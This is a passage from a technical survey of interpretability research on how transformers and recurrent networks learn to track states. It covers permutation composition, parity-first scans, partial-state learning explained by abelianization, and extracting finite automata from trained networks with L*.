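Li, Li and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-14B, on three types of task. After they adjusted for differences between the tasks, edits that improved the result changed the model's later internal vectors slightly more than edits that had no effect. They then tried to undo the improvement by restoring the original vectors, but the results were inconclusive. None of their internal measures worked consistently across all three types of task.

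## Shuffled objects: two learned ways of composing permutations

Probing and patching have given clearer results for shuffled objects than for conversations. In experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers tracked three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, and they matched either an associative scan or the version of it that starts with parity.

### Three objects and five

Each input is a permutation, which assigns each object a position. In the study's notation, 42315 sends the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If the next input is 12534, the order becomes DBAEC. The network must output the current order after every input. There are 6 possible orders of three objects and 120 of five.

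A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. An odd input flips the parity of the current order and an even input preserves it, so the parity depends only on how many odd inputs there have been. Here is an example that starts from ABC:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | swap the last two | move the last to the front | swap the first two | move the last to the front |
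| Order | ACB | BAC | ABC | CAB |
| Odd inputs so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity | odd | odd | even | even |
| Last object | B | C | C | B |

Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so it is even. The last row will be useful later.

With three objects, the rest of the state is also easy to compute once the parity is known. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) splits the machine into a parity bit and a cycle of three states, which turns one way when the parity is even and the other way when it is odd. This is the same structure as the vehicle on the ring, with three stops instead of four. Two rounds of counting are enough for any number of inputs.

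Five objects don't allow this, and tracking them is as hard as tracking any finite automaton, because one can translate an automaton's inputs into a sequence of shuffles. The translation uses a method from Barrington's theorem that turns "and" into a shuffle. To compute "x and y", the method does rearrangement P, does rearrangement Q, undoes P and then undoes Q, skipping both P steps if x is false and both Q steps if y is false. If only x is false, Q and its reversal still happen, and the objects end up where they started. The same is true of P if only y is false, and if both are false nothing moves. If both are true, the objects end up in a new order, as long as P followed by Q gives a different result from Q followed by P.

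With five objects, one can choose P and Q so that the resulting shuffle can serve as the P or Q of a larger condition, which allows nesting to any depth. With three or four objects, the effect disappears after a few levels. A scan can test whether the automaton is in a given state using nested conditions whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so five objects can encode the answer.

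But every "and" makes the sequence about four times as long, so the translation can be far longer than the original input. The translation shows that five-object tracking is a hard enough test problem, but it doesn't show that a network trained on this problem could track other machines, or that networks trained on other machines would use the same method. Li and colleagues leave this last question open.

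### Predictions of the four algorithms

Permutations are particularly convenient for a scan because the combined effect of several permutations is another permutation. A network can therefore use the same encoding for an input, for the effect of a stretch of inputs and for the current order. In the gridworld, by contrast, the combined effect of several moves is a list of destinations, while the state is a single cell.

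Scaled up to 100 inputs and 12 layers, and with the version that starts with parity (the "parity-associative" algorithm) added, the signatures are roughly as follows:

| Algorithm | Positions where a probe can read the state | Positions where a probe can read the parity | Shortest prefix whose restoration changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more per layer, about 12 at the end | same as the state, or none | one position longer per layer |
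| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers | the whole sequence, after those layers |
| Associative | doubles per layer, all after 7 | same as the state, or none | doubles per layer |
| Parity-associative | doubles per layer | all, after a few early layers | depends on the parities compared |

The parallel algorithm is a candidate only for three objects, because constant depth is probably not enough for five. The parity-associative algorithm appears to be new, as Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of it.

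Its patching signature mixes two patterns, depending on whether the clean and corrupted sequences produce final orders of the same parity. The sequences differ only in their first input, so the final orders have the same parity exactly when the two first inputs do. In that case, the patch has to restore only the remaining information, and the scores follow the scan's curve. If the parities differ, the last position contains the corrupted parity once the early layers have computed it, and restoring earlier positions can't correct it. The patch then restores everything except the parity, unless it covers the whole sequence. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the scores include a middle region where patching restores about half of the difference.

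### What the networks learned

For each number of objects, the dataset contained a million different sequences of 100 random permutations, with 90% used for training and the rest for analysis. The main model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model with about 160 million parameters, pretrained on a large collection of text called the Pile. Li and colleagues trained it further for 20 passes over the data, with the correct order as a label at every position. They also used other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, with and without pretraining.

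Patching divided the trained networks into two groups, one with the associative signature and one with the parity-associative. Both occurred with three objects and with five, even among networks that differed only in the order of their training data. Probing gave the same division. In every network, the number of positions with a readable state grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it would in a scan. In the parity-associative networks, the parity also became readable in early layers. At around the second layer in three-object networks, a state probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if it could detect the parity but not distinguish the three orders that share it.

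The networks showed no sign of the sequential or parallel algorithm. The parallel algorithm's absence is more surprising, since it would work for three objects and the parity-associative networks already carried out its first stage. They could have finished by counting steps around the three-state cycle, but they seem to have used a scan to compute the rest.

In some associative networks, a linear probe could read the parity in the last layer, while in others it could read the full state but couldn't find the parity in any layer. This can happen even though the full state determines the parity. Suppose the network places the six orders at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even orders alternating. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other five, which lets a linear probe identify each order, but no straight line can separate the odd corners from the even ones.

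The probing results barely changed when Li and colleagues trained ten probes on different parts of the data, with standard deviations below 0.001. Patching results were also similar across 200 pairs of inputs. These checks show that the measurements are stable for the networks Li and colleagues examined, but they don't show how much other networks of the same type would differ.

### Attention to odd inputs

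The two groups also differed in their attention patterns. The parity-associative networks had early heads that put more weight on odd inputs than on even ones. Li and colleagues gave each head a score, the percentage of sequence lengths at which this preference was statistically significant. These are the three highest scores in one network of each type:

| Objects | Type | Highest | Second | Third |
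|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
| 3 | associative | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| 5 | associative | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

All the high-scoring heads were in the first four layers. Some responded only to part of the sequence, for example to odd inputs near the middle or near the end, so several heads together may supply the count. The scores don't show how the network turns a count into "odd" or "even", or whether it would fail without these heads.

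In the associative networks, the strongest attention links to the final position formed a tree, with wider gaps between positions in later layers. The tree contained extra and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect they were seeing several trees at once, because the network computes answers for other positions at the same time.

Another patching test supports this picture for both types. In the early layers, setting the vector at any single position to zero did a lot of damage. Deeper in the network, the positions that mattered were further apart, as expected if each vector summarises a longer stretch. In the last layers, no single earlier position mattered.

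### A prism of six states

In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the vectors near the end of the network formed a triangular prism. One direction separated the three even orders from the three odd ones. The vectors formed three clusters, each containing one even and one odd order, in the plane perpendicular to that direction.

One network had the clusters {123, 213}, {312, 132} and {231, 321}. The two orders in each cluster differ by a swap of the first two digits, so the cluster determines the last digit and the parity then determines the order of the other two. The same is true in the table of moves above, where ACB and CAB both end in B but differ in parity.

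The pairs varied between networks, and Li and colleagues suggest that each network may have learned to build the permutations from a different swap and rotation. The pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because any pairing would fit. There are only six ways to pair the three even orders with the three odd ones, and each corresponds to a swap of two fixed positions or two fixed objects. The prism does show that the network separates the state into its parity and the place of one object.

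In the one five-object network that Li and colleagues show, the vectors again separated by parity. They also formed four clusters according to the position of object 1, with positions 4 and 5 sharing a cluster. Parity and the exact position of one object still leave 12 possible orders, so the network must encode the rest in directions that the three-dimensional picture doesn't include.

### Errors on longer sequences

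Both types were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Li and colleagues measured a cutoff, the length at which accuracy first falls below 98%. In associative networks, the cutoffs for the state and the parity were the same. In parity-associative networks, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the state did, so the second stage failed first. Associative networks tended to learn faster and stay correct on longer sequences than parity-associative ones.

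It isn't clear exactly what goes wrong in the second stage. The description of the parity-associative algorithm deliberately does not specify how the network combines the remaining information from two stretches, and different networks seemed to represent this information differently. Li and colleagues call the mechanism brittle and suggest that it may rely partly on heuristics or memorised cases.

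The associative networks also have a cutoff, even though a scan with 12 layers could in principle handle 4,096 inputs. Training on 100 inputs requires only seven rounds of combining, so a network doesn't have to learn more. Each layer has its own weights, so what one layer learns doesn't transfer to the next. This would explain a cutoff near 128. An earlier cutoff suggests that unfamiliar positions also cause errors.

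*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tested an architecture with a built-in scan that uses the same learned module to combine elements throughout. With five objects, the architecture kept a very low error rate on sequences much longer than those in training. Scanning can therefore extend to new lengths, but ordinary transformers don't seem to learn a version that does.

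### What decides between the two

A network's type can be identified early in training. Associative networks learn the parity and the state together, gradually extending both to longer sequences. Parity-associative networks first learn the parity for all 100 positions and only then make much progress on the state. Li and colleagues therefore classified most networks by their cutoffs after 10,000 training steps, about 7% of training, instead of waiting for the complete patching and probing signatures.

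Architecture and earlier training had the largest effect on which type a model became, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, whether or not they had already trained on text. Pythia models tended to become associative if they had trained on text first and parity-associative if they hadn't. The two architectures differ in how they represent positions and in whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel, but the study doesn't isolate which difference matters. Even within one architecture, the order of the training data could change the outcome.

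The researchers then tried to steer the choice with a preliminary task:

| Preliminary task | Result for three objects |
|---|---|
| Predict only the parity | parity-associative |
| Predict the next item in documents with recurring "topics" | associative |
| Predict the next item in random documents | no change in the proportions |
| Track sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and 100 inputs | 2 of 5 GPT-2 models associative, 3 parity-associative |

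Training on parity first turned even text-trained Pythia models, which usually become associative, into parity-associative ones. A training penalty that made an early layer encode the parity had a similar effect. But a network that has just learned parity will probably still predict it well after 10,000 further steps, whatever it goes on to learn, so classifying networks by their early cutoffs could exaggerate how far this training determines the final mechanism.

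The effect of the topic documents is harder to explain. These documents used the six permutations as a vocabulary, and each mixed four topics in which some permutations were much more common than others. Predicting the next item didn't require composing anything. Yet networks trained on this task first always became associative, and a second set of topics gave the same result. The random documents did not have this effect, so training on the same symbols doesn't explain it. It is unclear which feature of the topic documents matters.

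Gradually increasing the sequence length didn't favour either the associative or the parity-associative networks, although it was meant to make parity less useful at the start. All five networks reached perfect accuracy on 25 inputs. When the length rose to 50, only the associative networks were already accurate on the new positions, so the two types had diverged before the longer sequences appeared.

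### Later tests of the findings

In a partial replication, Zhang and Li trained four Pythia-160M models on three objects and used the same early classification. The one model with earlier training on text became associative, as expected. Of the other three, two became associative and one parity-associative, whereas Li and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. The results support the existence of two types, but four models are too few for a reliable estimate of the proportions. The replication also generated new sequences throughout instead of repeating a fixed set.

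Zhang and Li also varied the depth. They trained the same architecture on three objects with eight random seeds per depth, and recorded the first position at which accuracy fell below 98% after 10,000 steps:

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median first position below 98% | 6.5 | 9 | 15 | 39 |
| Most inputs a scan could cover | 8 | 16 | 128 | 4,096 |

The medians stay within the scan's limits, but they grow by much less than a factor of two per layer. So at this stage of training, the deeper networks were far from making full use of a scan.

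For five objects, Zhang and Li trained much narrower networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, using 36 pairs of random seeds, and none became associative. The networks either learned the parity without the full order or made no progress. They had at most about 10 million parameters, so the failures may reflect the set-up more than a problem with the earlier findings. A run of the original study's code on five objects also stayed at chance, but this wasn't an exact replication because it used a low-precision number format that Li and colleagues had used only for models with more than 700 million parameters.

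*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) raises a different doubt, because its transformers appeared to learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths. They had to give only the final order after a sequence of permutations of five objects. If they had learned a shared scan, they should have been able to reuse almost all the work for 40 inputs when given 41. Both findings may be correct, because the networks in the original study had to give every intermediate order, which encourages reuse of work between positions.

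Those labels make the task much easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) cites them as a difference from its own task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found that small transformers given only the final answer as a label learned essentially nothing on any of the four groups tested. With a label at every position, some learned at least the parity of five shuffled objects. The two mechanisms may therefore depend on feedback that ordinary text rarely provides, since it seldom states the full situation after every change.

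### From symbols to sentences

The published version of the study includes a small test in English. Li and colleagues replaced the permutations of three objects with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front", and trained two Pythia-160M models to give the final order. Both showed the exponential pattern of a scan.

Surprisingly, the types were reversed from the symbolic task. The text-trained model had the parity-associative signature, while the one trained from scratch looked more like an associative network, although the researchers weren't sure it used the same algorithm. The reversal could be chance, since there was only one model of each kind. The text-trained model also computed the answer in unusually early layers, perhaps because it could already process such instructions. The patching was less exact than on the symbolic task, because a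 swap took five tokens and a rotation seven, so the same patch could cover different numbers of instructions in the two sequences.

The test shows that the signatures can remain when simple sentences replace symbols, but both models had been trained specifically on this task. In MIT's article about the study, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), the researchers say that fine-tuning larger models such as GPT-4.1 would probably give similar results, because size had little effect in their experiments. They planned to use code and stories to test models without this special training. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that, with more realistic descriptions of changing objects, language models instead gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is known.

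Even for the symbolic task, the evidence for a scan could be more direct. The probes tested only for the current order and its parity. If the model uses a scan, then after three layers the vector at position 50 should encode the combined effect of inputs 43 to 50. Replacing that vector with one from a run in which those eight inputs are different but have the same combined effect should then leave the later answers unchanged.

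## When a model knows only part of the state

Li and colleagues found that parity-associative networks learn whether an arrangement of objects is odd or even before they learn the arrangement itself. Zhang and Li trained smaller transformers that mostly learned only this kind of partial answer. After the first few inputs, these networks identified a class of possible states and guessed almost evenly among its members.

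### Three classes of four

The group A4, which consists of the even shuffles of four objects, is a good example because its classes are not simply "odd" and "even". If the objects start as ABCD, they can reach 12 arrangements. One can sort these by the object that is in the same half of the row as A:

| A's partner | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| B | ABCD, BADC, CDAB, DCBA |
| C | ACDB, CABD, BDCA, DBAC |
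| D | ADBC, DACB, BCAD, CBDA |

The four shuffles that turn ABCD into the arrangements in the top row form a *subgroup*, a smaller group within the larger one, because combining any two of them gives one of the same four. A subgroup divides the whole group into classes of equal size, called *cosets*, and here there are three cosets of four shuffles each.

A network can find A's partner without knowing the full arrangement. Each even shuffle moves the partner zero, one or two steps around the cycle B, C, D. For example, "move the third object to the front" and "keep the first object in place and move the second to the end" each move it one step. Applying both to ABCD gives DACB in one order and CBDA in the other, but A's partner is D in both. The network therefore only needs to add up the steps modulo 3, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

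The finest division into classes with this property gives the group's *abelianization*. For all shuffles of three or more objects, the only classes are odd and even. For the even shuffles of five objects (A5), all 60 arrangements are in one class, so knowing the class gives no information about the arrangement.

### The right class and a random member

Zhang and Li's standard network had four layers and about 3 million parameters. It was trained on sequences of 100 inputs drawn at random from the whole group, with the correct state as a label at every position. On A4, these networks typically gave the exact arrangement reliably for only about four inputs. From position 17 to 100, one of them identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, very close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four arrangements in a class.

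The same calculation works for other groups. If the class is right, the chance of getting the exact state should be one divided by the class size:

| Task | States | Class size | Predicted accuracy within the class | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with four stops and two directions | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| All shuffles of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
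| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| All shuffles of four objects (S4) | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |

The ranges cover two or three networks per task, some of which trained twice as long as the others. Every network identified the class at least 99.7% of the time. A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the size of the classes, not their number.

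Two controls also fit the prediction. On a group of eight rotations, where the order of inputs never matters and each class has only one member, the networks were about 99% accurate. On A5, where the only class has 60 members, their accuracy stayed at chance.

Zhang and Li found that the A4 network's output probabilities within the correct class differed from an even split by only 0.0002 bits on average. Choosing one of the four members with certainty would give a difference of 2 bits. The accuracy figures alone don't show that the networks guess evenly, because a network that confidently chose one member could also be right a quarter of the time. Linear probes could also read the class from the last layer of the A4 networks, but they were at chance on which member it was. This doesn't prove that the information is absent.

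In another check, Zhang and Li grouped states by each network's average predictions, without specifying the groups in advance. In 38 of 41 saved networks, this recovered exactly the classes of the abelianization. In the other three, the average predictions distinguished every state.

Longer training mostly improved the first few positions. One S4 network trained for five million updates, or about 1.3 billion sequences, and ended up tracking the exact arrangement for nine inputs. From position 17 onwards, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. In those cases, it got the exact arrangement right only 8.28% of the time, still about the one in 12 expected from guessing among arrangements with that parity. It didn't learn the intermediate division into six classes of four arrangements either. Longer training could also make tracking worse, as when a network for the ring with four stops tracked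 37 inputs after about three million updates but only 21 after five million.

### What the input counts determine

An *order-blind* predictor is one whose output depends only on how often each input has occurred. Zhang and Li proved that, with three or more inputs, such a predictor can correctly predict a property of the state on every sequence if and only if the property has the same value for all members of each abelianization class.

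The main step of the proof is to swap two neighbouring inputs. The swap leaves the counts unchanged, so the prediction can't change, although the state may, as in the example of DACB and CBDA. By varying the inputs before the swap, we can link any two members of a class through a chain of such pairs. An order-blind predictor must therefore give the same answer for every member of the class.

Some sequences allow a better guess. If all the inputs are the same shuffle, for example, their counts determine the final arrangement. But this advantage disappears quickly as random sequences get longer. Let Cₜ be the best average accuracy an order-blind predictor can reach after t inputs, and let f be the class size. For a finite group with all inputs equally likely, Zhang and Li proved that

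0 ≤ Cₜ − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2ᵗ⁺¹).

For A4, a method that ignores the order of the inputs can achieve at most 50% accuracy after three inputs, 27% after eight and about 25.02% after 17. The trained networks almost reach these limits.

To test whether the networks ignore order, Zhang and Li shuffled the inputs before each position and compared the predictions, using 28 networks on seven groups. Beyond the positions that a network could track exactly, the average change was at most 0.016 bits, on a scale where completely different predictions score 1. So the networks almost ignore order at these positions, and they probably count inputs much as parity networks count 1s. The theorem doesn't explain why training leads to this solution.

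### Networks that keep more

In experiments with a set-up adapted from Liu and colleagues' study and a restricted set of inputs, 5 of 21 networks learned finer classes than the abelianization gives. One of them received only odd shuffles of four objects and learned six classes of four arrangements each. It identified the class almost perfectly for the first 20 inputs, but only 72% of the time at position 100. Within the class, it picked the right arrangement about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing among four. The six classes combine like shuffles of three objects, where order matters, so the network couldn't have found them from counts alone.

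Transformers can also learn a quantity that depends on the order of inputs throughout a long sequence. Zhang and Li trained three four-layer networks to follow a walker on a two-dimensional grid without walls. Each step north adds the walker's current east–west coordinate to a running total, and each step south subtracts it. For example, two steps east and then one north give a total of 2, while going north first gives 0. The networks got both coordinates and the total right about 98% of the time between positions 17 and 100. Beyond the training length, accuracy fell to between 27% and 37%.

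Zhang and Li found a direction along which the first layer's attention outputs varied with the east–west coordinate. Shifting the outputs along this direction raised the predicted total if the current step was north and lowered it if the step was south. This is what should happen if the network uses the coordinate to update the total, though the experiment doesn't identify the whole mechanism.

### Counting odd and even positions separately

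On the ring, the standard networks learned the vehicle's direction and whether its stop number was odd or even, but couldn't distinguish opposite stops. Their inputs could be any of the group's eight members. When Zhang and Li allowed only two inputs, r for "advance" and s for "reverse", three-layer networks in the set-up adapted from Liu and colleagues tracked the exact state more than 99.9% of the time.

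With only these two inputs, there is a method that doesn't follow the vehicle step by step. Let R be the number of advances so far and E the number of those at even positions in the sequence. The vehicle's stop is

(R mod 2) + 2 (E mod 2).

In the earlier example, the inputs were advance, reverse, advance, advance, advance, reverse. Of the four advances, only the one at position 4 is at an even position, so the formula gives 0 + 2 = 2, which is the correct stop. The direction still depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even.

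The formula works because an input's position contains information about what came before it. If the third advance is at position 5, the four earlier inputs are two advances and two reversals, so the vehicle moves forward at that step. On a ring of four stops, moving back one stop is the same as moving forward three, so each backward step adds two more to the total than a forward step. We therefore only need to know whether the number of backward steps is odd or even, which R and E determine.

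Linear regressions on the vectors entering the last layer predicted the number of advances at odd positions and the number at even positions, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. The parity of these counts became readable only in the final layer.

Zhang and Li then tested whether the networks use these separate counts. They made a second version of a sequence by changing one input at an odd position and one at an even position. They ran the network on the original, but replaced the vectors at all the odd positions with those from the second version. If the network counts the two kinds of position separately, it should respond only to the change at the odd position. If each vector instead contains the vehicle's state up to that point, the answer should depend on which change comes later, and could reflect both.

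The networks responded only to the change at the odd position. The effect was incomplete at first because the vector at the final position still contained information from the original sequence. When Zhang and Li replaced that vector too, the networks gave the predicted answer in 76% to 100% of cases at positions 32 and 64.

They preregistered 18 criteria and tested two new networks against them. One network met all 18 and the second met 14. The second network scored 0.76 on one criterion that required 0.80, and missed the other three by 0.004 to 0.06. The evidence for separate counts is therefore strong, though less clear in the second network.

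Adding a third input that does nothing removes the shortcut, because the position no longer reveals the number of reversals. In another preregistered experiment, three networks with this extra input tracked only the first 23 to 26 inputs exactly and then guessed between two stops. Networks can also fail to learn the shortcut when it is available, as Zhang and Li's standard networks did with only "advance" and "reverse".

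Given these results, Liu and colleagues' networks may have succeeded with the ring by counting advances at odd and even positions instead of adding up signed movements, because both methods give the same answers.

### How recurrent networks learn the state

Recurrent networks of the same size did much better when the inputs included all members of the group. Zhang and Li trained 18 LSTMs and 18 GRUs, a similar type of recurrent network, on the ring, A4 and S4, and all 36 learned to track the exact state.

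Some recurrent networks learned the task in stages that the standard transformers never showed. With all shuffles of five objects, one LSTM first learned the position of one object, then of two, then of three, and finally the whole arrangement. Its accuracy in the first three stages was about 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2. On A5, where the transformers remained at chance, three LSTMs and three GRUs went through a stage where they had learned the positions of only two objects. That leaves three possible arrangements of the others, so the networks were right about a third of the time. All six then reached nearly perfect accuracy, although one LSTM later lost it. At a higher learning rate, three GRUs got only 3–4% right even after much longer training.

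Partial knowledge of this kind suits a network that updates a state at every step, because an object's current position and the next shuffle determine where it goes. But a scan has to combine summaries of whole stretches of input. Suppose the first stretch moves object A from position 1 to position 3. A's final position then depends on where the second stretch moves the object in position 3. A summary of the second stretch that records only what happens to the object in position 1 doesn't contain this.

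Zhang and Li proved more generally that any subgroup gives classes that can be updated one input at a time, but that summaries of stretches of input can be combined only if the subgroup is *normal*. A subgroup is normal if multiplying it by any group element gives the same class whether the element is on the left or the right. The classes for A4 in the table above come from a normal subgroup, but the classes that record the positions of only some of the five objects do not.

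This fits the difference between the two kinds of network, but it doesn't prove that transformers can't learn the other classes. One did when Zhang and Li fed vectors from each position back into the network at the next position. The same stage appeared when they repeated the run with the same random seed, but not with two other seeds. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) also found that feedback helps with five objects. A standard transformer solved sequences of at most six inputs, even with eight times the training budget, while a transformer with feedback and the same depth solved every length in the training range.

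Recurrence can also be efficient in theory. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues construct a recurrent network that combines group elements one at a time, and its width doesn't grow with the sequence's length.

But carrying information forward isn't enough by itself. Zhang and Li also tested Mamba-2, a *state-space model*, which processes a sequence by updating an internal state more simply than an LSTM does. On each of the three groups, two of the three two-layer models learned the abelianization but still guessed within its classes. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* similarly places Mamba between the two extremes on five objects. It learned separate solutions for different sequence lengths, but less so than transformers did.

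### Changing the state and following it forward

Zhang and Li tested whether the six A5 networks carry the positions of the two objects forward. They averaged the internal vectors for each of the 20 possible pairs of positions. In four networks, these averages lay in three dimensions and formed the corners of a nearly regular dodecahedron. Each input permuted the 20 averages much as a rotation of the dodecahedron would. In the other two networks, the averages lay in seven dimensions.

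They then replaced only the part of the vector in these dimensions with the corresponding part from another sequence. Over the next 50 inputs, the networks gave answers consistent with the new positions 90% to 99.9% of the time. The networks had stored the partial state in these dimensions and continued to update it.

A similar experiment on transformers gave a very different result. In 40 saved networks, Zhang and Li replaced the whole vector at position 51 before the last attention layer. Five positions later, the median network gave the replacement's class in only 0.06% of cases and the original class in 99.6%. This would be expected if the network works out the class again at each position. The test can't rule out a state spread over several positions, and in some networks the replacement didn't fully change the answer even at position 51.

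### Transformers that track 100 inputs

Li and colleagues' transformers learned the exact arrangement of three or five objects for about 100 inputs. Their inputs also included all possible shuffles, so restricted inputs can't explain the better result. But several other things differed:

| | Li and colleagues' main set-up | Zhang and Li's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Width | 768 | 256 |
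| Parameters | about 160 million | about 3 million |
| Training sequences | 900,000, used 20 times each | 19 million, used once each |
| Updates | about 141,000 | about 74,000 |
| Earlier training on text | usually | no |

The total number of sequences processed was nearly the same, about 18 million and 19 million. The five-million-update S4 run used about 70 times as many sequences and still didn't get past parity on long ones, so more training alone isn't enough for a network of that size. Some of Li and colleagues' networks succeeded without earlier training on text, so that training isn't essential.

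Depth probably matters for five objects, since a scan with four layers can cover at most 16 inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5. They couldn't get the networks to learn long sequences directly, so they started with two inputs and repeatedly doubled the length. Their original 24-layer networks reached the maximum length of 128. But depth isn't the whole explanation, because shuffles of three or four objects have solutions whose depth doesn't grow with length. In Zhang and Li's experiments, narrow 12-layer networks still failed on five objects, and gradually increasing the length gave no clear benefit in four-layer networks.

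Networks with the larger architecture do sometimes track only part of the state. Zhang and Li trained eight 12-layer networks of Li and colleagues' type on three objects, and after 10,000 updates seven had learned parity ahead of the full arrangement. A separate network that also learned parity first guessed almost evenly among the three arrangements with the right parity. Li and colleagues' parity-associative networks later learned the rest, but Zhang and Li stopped training too early to show whether theirs would too.

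Associative networks don't fit the class-size prediction. On inputs longer than they could handle, the ones Zhang and Li examined were often confidently wrong and no better than chance, even on parity.

Width and repeated data may also contribute. Doubling the width of the standard network didn't help on the ring, but Li and colleagues' models were even wider. Neither study isolates the effect of repeating the same sequences.

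Theory doesn't fully predict which parts of a state a transformer will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* derives a score that predicts the order in which a two-layer network learns the components of a group. Zhang and Li combined three shuffled objects with a separate counter modulo 3 and chose the input encoding so that the relevant components had equal scores. Their transformers still learned the counter almost perfectly but only the parity of the objects' ordering.

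Training signals that cancel out may be one obstacle. Suppose a network can't distinguish the four members of an A4 class. The correct label pushes it towards the first member on one sequence and towards the second on another. If the network processes these sequences alike, the pushes average out to an even split. At position 40, Zhang and Li found that the combined signal from such labels was only 0.8% to 3.3% of the total size of the individual signals. But changing the training signals to reduce this cancellation didn't help the network track more inputs, so the cancellation may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

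## Recovering a whole machine from a trained network

To group states by a network's predictions, Zhang and Li needed to know the true state after every input. Researchers can also start from the network and work out which machine, if any, fits its behaviour. This requires defining a state without referring to the network's internals.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives the number of states a finite automaton needs to recognise a *language*, which is a set of allowed strings. In the version in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), two strings are equivalent if every continuation makes either both of them allowed or neither. If there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, a finite automaton can recognise the language, and the smallest one has one state for each class. Such languages are called *regular*. The language of strings with an odd number of 1s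 has two classes, one for strings with an even number of 1s and one for strings with an odd number.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds these classes by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether a particular string is in the language. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

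L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each string and a column for each continuation. For the odd-parity language, it starts with the empty string as its only candidate state and tests every extension by one symbol. The only continuation at this stage is the empty one:

| String | In the language? | Role in the table |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | candidate state |
| 0 | no | extension |
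| 1 | yes | extension |

The row for 1 doesn't match any candidate, so 1 must lead to a new state. L* makes 1 a candidate and tests its extensions, 10 (yes) and 11 (no). Every extension now matches a candidate, so the table defines a machine with two states. The row for 11, for example, shows that a 1 leads from the "yes" state back to the "no" state. This machine is correct, and L* found it with five membership queries and one equivalence query.

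L* sometimes needs a longer continuation to tell two states apart. In a four-cell gridworld that reports only whether the walker is at a wall, the inputs R and RR lead to different middle cells with the same output. Adding L to each input brings the walker to a wall in the first case but not the second. L* then adds L as a column, which separates the two rows.

*Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses a trained transformer as the teacher and extracts *Moore machines*, automata whose output at each step depends only on the current state. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can check every possible input, so Adriaensen and Maene adapted a method that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had published for recurrent networks in 2018. The method divides the network's final vectors into regions,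 treats each region as a state and compares the resulting machine with the one L* has proposed. When the two machines disagree, either the network's output shows that the proposed machine is wrong, which gives L* a counterexample, or the regions are too coarse and the method splits them.

The transformers had one layer and learned to name the target machine's state after every symbol. Adriaensen and Maene trained three per language on sequences of 32 symbols, then measured how often the networks agreed with the extracted machines:

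| Language or machine | States | Agreement at length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Starts with 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Two-cell gridworld | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Three-cell gridworld | 3 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Brackets, one deep | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets, up to two deep | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length divisible by 2 | 2 | 100% | 64% | 44% |
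| Length divisible by 3 | 3 | 100% | 54% | 26% |
| Parity | 2 | 98% | 61% | 55% |

Three of the 27 extractions ran out of time, two for the deeper brackets and one for parity. All the others gave a machine with the right number of states.

But an extracted machine can be correct for the task and still describe the network poorly. On sequences of 1,000 symbols, the networks that tracked length modulo 3 agreed with their extracted machines no more often than random guessing among three states would. The search for counterexamples can miss errors that occur only on long inputs, because it moves from state to state and short inputs can reach every state of such a small machine.

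L* assumes that the teacher is always right, so it can take a single error on a short input as evidence of an extra state. In an extended version of their study, Adriaensen and Maene describe the method as intolerant of noise. When an extraction ran out of time, the large, unfinished machine matched the network only slightly better than the intended machine did.

A machine extracted from a transformer describes only the transformer's outputs. The arrows in its diagram needn't correspond to any step inside the network, because a transformer's vector at one position doesn't determine its vector at the next. A recurrent network does carry its vector forward, so it is already a machine of some kind. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses this to extract small machines from recurrent networks by grouping similar vectors. It can then prove properties of the extracted machine, but the proofs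 apply to the network only under further conditions.

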